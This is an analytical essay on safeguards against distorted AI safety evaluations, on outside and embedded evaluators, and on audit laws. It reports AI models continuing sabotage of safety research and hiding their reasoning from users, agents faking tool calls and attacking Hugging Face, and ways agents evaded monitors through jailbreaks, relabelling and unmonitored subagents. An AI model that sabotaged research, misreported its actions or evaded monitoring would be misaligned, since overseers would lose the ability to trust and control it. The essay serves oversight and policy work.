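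Medicine offers some evidence that committing to a measure in advance matters. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only two did. Other things changed too, and better standard care may have left new treatments less room to help, but such a large drop suggests that some earlier researchers had chosen their main measure after seeing the data.

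### Approving, regrading and repeating

Two-person approval covers changes made after the plan is fixed. When one engineer proposes a change to the test software or the grading instructions, the system blocks it until a second person signs off. The block has to be automatic because people can bypass a rule requiring review, as someone at xAI did in May 2025 when they changed Grok's prompt. People who approve dozens of changes a week may also stop reading them, so the company could occasionally submit a deliberately faulty change to see whether anyone objects.

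In blind regrading, a second grader gets the transcripts without the first grades, the model's name or the score needed to cross the threshold. Her chance of catching an error depends heavily on which transcripts she checks. In the earlier example, graders marked three successful hacking attempts as failures, which left 29 successes and 21 failures. If the second grader checks ten of the 50 transcripts at random, she has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one of the three. If she picks her ten at random from the 21 failures, the chance rises to 88%. A company worried about false alarms, where failures are marked as successes, would sample the successes instead.

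Repetition goes further, because another team runs the test again with its own software and prompts. Of these methods, it is the best at detecting weak elicitation, since the second team may find an approach the first never tried, but it takes the most skilled labour. Small differences between the teams' scores would mean little. If each team drew its own 50 tasks and the true success rate was 64%, chance alone could easily separate their scores by up to 19 percentage points. A company with few specialists could have the second team repeat only the tests whose scores fell just below a threshold.

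### Records that nobody can quietly change

A tamper-evident log uses the same fingerprints. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone deletes run 212, the fingerprint stored with run 213 no longer matches the entry before it, and a simple program can detect the mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log could delete the run and recalculate every later fingerprint. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to a place where its staff cannot alter it. Surety, an American company that certifies digital documents, has done this since the 1990s by printing a fingerprint in The New York Times. An AI company could send its latest fingerprint each day to its board's committee or an outside evaluator.

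The log does not prove that an entry was true when someone made it, or that it includes every run. An engineer could try the test privately on another machine, see a worrying score and then run and log a weaker version. A reviewer might detect this by comparing the log with the company's records of computing use. If the logged runs account for 2,000 hours of processor time and the team used 5,000, she should ask what the other 3,000 were for.

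### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

Outsiders also can't tell from a log which model the company really tested. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The company loads the test and the model into this area. The chip takes a fingerprint of each, runs the test, and signs the fingerprints and the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the model's fingerprint with the released version's. This doesn't require the company to reveal its model or the people who wrote the test to reveal their questions.

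Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this system in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and tried it on Llama 3.1, a model Meta had made public. The extra computing time can be small. Zhu and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found that the secure mode of Nvidia's AI chips slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, and barely slowed large models and long texts.

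Secure processors are a weaker safeguard if the AI company owns the machines. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from secure processors made by Intel and AMD. It requires physical access, which an outsider would rarely get but the company's own staff might. Running the test in someone else's data centre would reduce the risk.

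A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The company first publishes a fingerprint of its model. When it runs the model, it produces a mathematical proof that this model gave this output for this input. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the model's inner workings.

These proofs take much longer to produce. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If each of 50 hacking tasks required 200 such passes, at 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 2,500 hours, or more than 100 days on one machine. Leading models are far larger. The proofs also cover only the model, so they would not show whether the computer it was attacking had been set up properly.

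In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible" and recommend pilot projects. Secure hardware could probably already help with short tests with fixed questions, but long tests in which a model uses other software are harder to protect from tampering.

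| Safeguard | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance | A threshold moved or tasks dropped after the scores came in | Unsuitable tasks chosen at the start |
| Two-person approval | One person's secret change to software or instructions | A change that both people want |
| Blind regrading | Grades bent towards a wanted result | Instructions that mislead both graders |
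| Repetition by another team | Weak elicitation, faulty software | Assumptions that both teams share |
| Tamper-evident log | Deleted or altered runs | False entries and runs outside the log |
| Secure hardware | A substituted model or test program | Weak prompts, physical attacks on the chip |
| Cryptographic proof | A substituted model or invented output | Weak prompts, faults outside the model |

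None of these safeguards corrects a badly chosen test. A company might ask a model 200 textbook questions about viruses when the real danger is that the model can help a novice rescue a failed experiment. The company could settle the questions in advance, grade the answers blind and prove every answer mathematically, and the result would still be little evidence of that danger. The precautions might even make the result more misleading by making it look rigorous. Someone who understands the danger and has no stake in the launch needs to review the tasks before the team commits to them.

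### Can an AI be the second reviewer?

AI reviewers can help because they can read every transcript, including the runs that testers discarded, and have no promotion at stake. But a model might overlook a distortion or go along with it. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview includes the possibility that an AI inside a company alters the results of safety research.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for such behaviour in 297 scenarios where four Claude models worked as research agents inside an AI company. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of the models sabotaged the research without prompting.

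A second test is more relevant to reviewers. AISI used another model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, then gave the unfinished work to the model under test as if that model had written it. The model could correct the problem, tell the user about it or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

When Mythos Preview continued work that included reasoning about sabotage, its output to the user differed from its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A company that used a model like Mythos Preview as a reviewer would therefore want to read its reasoning as well as its verdict.

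These rates don't measure how often an AI reviewer would miss a distorted test. The models were continuing what looked like their own work, whereas a reviewer would judge someone else's, and the distortion might be much subtler than sabotage. All four models could also reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in practice. Newer models may also behave differently.

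AISI sensibly had AI graders read the transcripts and people review the graders' findings. In the test without prompting, the graders flagged some apparent sabotage, but manual review showed that these flags were mistakes. Checking flagged cases removes false alarms but can't reveal what a grader missed. To find missed cases, people also have to read a random sample of the transcripts the grader passed.

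Using several copies of one model as reviewers would add little, since they would tend to miss the same things. METR advised Anthropic to use several different models for important reviews, ideally with people checking the models' judgements. Even different models would share a blind spot if the test team wrote their instructions, so someone outside the team should write them.

A company could test whether an AI reviewer catches distortions that a human reviewer misses. It could take 100 old evaluations, secretly distort 20 of them and give all 100 to both reviewers. If each missed four of the 20 and their mistakes were unrelated, fewer than one distortion would get past both on average. If they missed the same four, the AI would have caught nothing that the human missed.

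## What can outside evaluators and audit laws add?

Reviewers inside a company, human or AI, mostly work from material that their colleagues chose. Outside evaluators can bring different methods and don't depend on the company for promotion, though the company still controls what they see. How much they can detect depends on whether they test a model from outside, check that the company followed its safety framework, or work inside the company on an embedded assessment.

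### Testing, compliance reviews and embedded assessments

Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet, often before its release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outsiders early checkpoints to test. For GPT-5, it had them examine hacking, deception, the planning of laboratory work and how long the model could work alone, among other things.

This kind of testing is good at exposing weak elicitation. If a company reports that a model solved 59% of its hacking tasks and an outside team gets 80% on the same tasks with better prompts, the company's figure is too low. But the outside team can't tell whether the company's testers were careless, hopeful or dishonest. Outsiders don't see dropped runs or a manager's messages about deadlines, and they usually have to take the company's word that they are testing the same model its customers use. They may also get a lower score than the company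 did because they had less time.

A compliance review checks whether the company did what it promised in its safety framework. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised an outside review of its procedures, not the outcomes, about once a year. A reviewer might find an approval dated after the launch, or a change to the grading rules that no second person signed. Such findings would expose clumsy falsification, and pressure that made staff skip a required step.

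A compliance review is much weaker against motivated judgement, because a framework that asks for "holistic" judgement is easy to comply with. A company can also comply fully with a framework that asks for too little. The auditors at the Hinton drug laboratory reviewed forms and missed Annie Dookhan's fraud, and a compliance reviewer who never opens a transcript could make the same mistake.

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They can detect falsification and motivated judgement because they can compare a report with the raw runs and ask the engineer why elicitation stopped when it did. An embedded assessment is also the only one of the three with a good chance of revealing pressure from superiors, provided staff can talk to the evaluators in private.

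### What embedded evaluators found in 2026

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The system monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and an agent could change the label by altering a single setting. A bug left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, entirely unmonitored. Simple jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when they had been warned about the attack.

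Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within 24 hours. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so someone testing the model over the internet would probably have missed it.

But one person could examine only some of the monitoring in three weeks. METR's account does not mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether someone reads it in time. It also does not describe any formal route for taking the matter further if Anthropic had refused to fix the flaws.

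METR and Redwood Research did the next published assessment at OpenAI, after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse. Three people working eight hours a day for those six days would each have had to read more than two entries per second to finish them all.

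The investigators concluded that one of the models' main motives was to understand how the test's scorer worked. They also found the records unreliable. Agents had faked some of their tool calls, so in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, the recorded commands and outputs did not match what the agents had done. The investigators estimated that roughly another 10% of the activity was missing because of resets and runs that ended early. An evaluator looking for human tampering would first have to rule out these causes.

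OpenAI did not let the investigators question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. It could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

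A third assessment became public in October. METR and Redwood had each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to attack its monitoring system. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with all of their users' permissions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but that the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

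These assessments are good evidence that outsiders with deep access find faults that staff have missed. They are weaker evidence that outsiders would catch insider influence, because none of them examined how staff had run or graded a test for dangerous capabilities. Engineers usually have little reason to hide a software bug, but someone who had dropped inconvenient tasks from a test would probably be less helpful to outside evaluators.

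### Recommendations on access, publication and escalation

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, recommend that embedded evaluators get the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They say the company should grant further requests by default and give a specific reason when it refuses. They want assessments to run continuously because systems change quickly. To keep evaluators from growing too close to the company, they suggest rotating the evaluators or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

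They recommend publishing a detailed report at least every three months. The company could correct errors and redact narrow categories of sensitive information, but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the others.

A named senior employee responsible for safety would have to answer for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious cases to reach a government body if the company's own governance fails. They admit that this may be hard to set up while assessments are voluntary, since companies could decline to take part.

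These terms would help against insider influence, but the recommended minimum scope covers only agent monitoring, security controls and alignment, so a company could meet it without letting outside evaluators examine its biology or hacking tests. Adding a quarterly check to the scope would cover much of this gap. The evaluators would pick a recent dangerous-capability test at random, without warning, and reconstruct its score from the raw runs.

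Brundage and colleagues describe an audit of a whole company instead of a single system. Outside experts would use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify the company's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The experts would also examine how the company makes safety decisions, including decisions about models it uses only internally.

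One proposal would have auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. If insiders have distorted the company's choice of tasks, an auditor who accepts those tasks repeats the distortion. Audit conclusions would also expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major update.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels for leading AI developers generally, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The lowest level matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on information from the company, so an insider who controlled that information could still mislead the auditor.

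### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done about their pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. By December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise, while OpenAI had begun something more limited.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic staff can talk to the METR team as they would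 to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

Excluding architecture could matter because some designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, cannot. Anthropic could therefore stop SecureBio from publishing a finding that a biology test was too weak.

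OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for cooling-off periods, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The published terms differ considerably between evaluators.

| Evaluator | Planned work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with continuing access to assess models, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
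| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models undermine attempts to align or control them | Limited access, mainly to pre-approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and tests, nothing published about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, on alignment and monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
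| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI comes closest to a check on internal safety evaluations. Transluce's staff will look at selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs and the documents that OpenAI uses to argue that a model is safe. They could then notice a badly chosen task or a lenient grade. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access is not "employee-like". OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

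Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with the committee directly. But if Transluce found that staff had distorted a test of an unreleased model, it could not publish the result, and the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

Contact with staff is the weakest part of OpenAI's programme. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A tester who is not on the list therefore couldn't describe pressure from her manager to Apollo without the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none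 could read the company's internal Slack.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These points are fair for a first phase. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what Apollo could not examine.

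OpenAI set out its own terms for this work well before it signed the agreements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that the company had named four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a misleading test result, because the model could reach customers before anyone outside the company learned of the problem.

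Zvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, and the published terms support that view. The agreements may still lead to fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

### Access, money and people on the inside

Direct payment is less of a problem for the non-profit evaluators than one might expect. METR states in *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is not taking money from OpenAI for its pilot either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

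Access is harder to replace than funding, because a donor can pay an evaluator's salary but can't provide an unreleased model. Only a few companies have such models, and an evaluator that embarrasses one of them may not be invited back. That risk can make an evaluator more careful about its wording even if no company threatens it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the report, the companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR did not need their approval to publish the report itself.

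Commercial evaluators may have a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and since December 2025 the two companies have had a business partnership under which Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude. Accenture may keep the two kinds of work apart, but a harsh assessment could hurt a product it helps sell.

Bond ratings show how such a conflict can affect evaluations. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's during this period. After Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

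Evaluators also need people inside the company who will explain what the records mean. In October, OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, which may make his former colleagues more cautious, whatever the reason for the dismissal. Companies also have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator could take secrets to a competitor or lose them to hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key was only for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

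### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make outside auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that began with a court order in 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor, paid the fee and could hire someone else the next year.

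*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the usual audit system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

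Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit, which made their reports look realistic.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring better people. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about violations.

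The researchers randomised who got the new system, so their study is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose different auditors. But they introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and rechecking together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Perhaps rechecking alone would have produced most of the effect.

The Gujarat trial applies best to AI tests that someone else can rerun, such as hacking tasks, because a second technician can repeat a smoke measurement at the same chimney. Gujarat also had many factories and auditors, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models and few organisations can test them.

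### Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for an agreeable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
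|---|---|---|---|
| Company-chosen auditor | The company | The company | A strict auditor may lose the contract |
| Pooled funding | The company or the fund | All developers, through a levy | Does not secure access |
| Public assignment | A public body | The company or a fund | Few qualified evaluators, political pressure |
| Insurance | The insurer | The company, through premiums | The insurer bears only part of the harm |

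Pooled funding would be the easiest to introduce. Each developer could pay a levy based on its spending on computing, and an independent fund would pay the evaluators. A developer could no longer save money by dismissing a strict evaluator, but it could still deny that evaluator access. If companies controlled the fund's board, they could collectively favour agreeable evaluators.

Public assignment of evaluators would deal more directly with the problem of companies choosing their own. A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each danger and pick one at random. It would have to exclude those with conflicts of interest, which might leave only one or two evaluators for biology. Assignment is also unpopular with those who lose the choice. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law replaced this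 with a requirement to study the idea.

Bank supervision combines the two approaches. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. The US agency that supervises national banks charges them fees but chooses the examiners itself. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end its agreement with METR. However, banks don't always fix the problems that examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

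An insurer that covers harm from AI would have its own money at stake, so it would have a reason to hire a strict evaluator to find out how dangerous a model is. Insurers have inspected steam boilers for the same reason since the 19th century. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require AI companies that sell to the government to carry explicit cover for them.

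However, insurers limit what they pay. Suppose a launch carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost society $100 billion, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. If a $20 million evaluation led to safeguards that halved that chance, it would save society $500 million on average but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. Insurance is better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as those from faulty code or stolen data, than to the catastrophes that capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

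Random rechecking could accompany any of these arrangements. If a public body reran a random 20% of tests, it would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of rerunning at least one of five distorted tests. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found some evidence that such inspections work. Among foreign accounting firms with American-listed clients, those open to inspection reported serious weaknesses in their clients more often than those whose governments kept the inspectors out.

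Of these options, the strongest evidence supports having a public body assign evaluators, paying them from a central fund, and rechecking their work at random. Regulators could begin with hacking tests, which can feasibly be rerun, while pooled funding helps train more evaluators for biology.

### What the law requires

The EU has gone furthest in requiring outside tests of models. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must take the added uncertainty into account. The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August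 2026.

Meta declined to sign the code, and companies that don't sign must show some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories choose their own evaluators, and the rule does not require embedded access. The rule mainly helps against weak elicitation and would do little to expose pressure on a tester.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires compliance reviews. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether they comply with that part of the law. An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own framework, but the law does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is dangerous. The developer also hires the auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

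California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

Two other Californian proposals from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would have given developers a strong incentive to take part, but it could also have led the private bodies to compete for developers by making certification easy. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors from 2027 and a way to report their misconduct. This would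 have made bad auditors easier to identify, but the bill would not have required anyone to hire a good auditor.

An audit law can also fail if companies decide whether it applies to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, but the researchers could not tell because the law gave employers so much discretion. Laws on frontier AI can reduce this problem by using computing power and revenue to define which companies they cover.

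The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of these laws. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

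The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. But a company can keep a promise of independent assessment while giving evaluators much less access than Altman had pledged. If the company later ended that access, the accord would give the evaluators no right to regain it.

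California also sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and test records, including those outside the scope of its agreements with assessors. This may uncover more about past pressure on testers than a voluntary assessment could, but only long after OpenAI released the models concerned.
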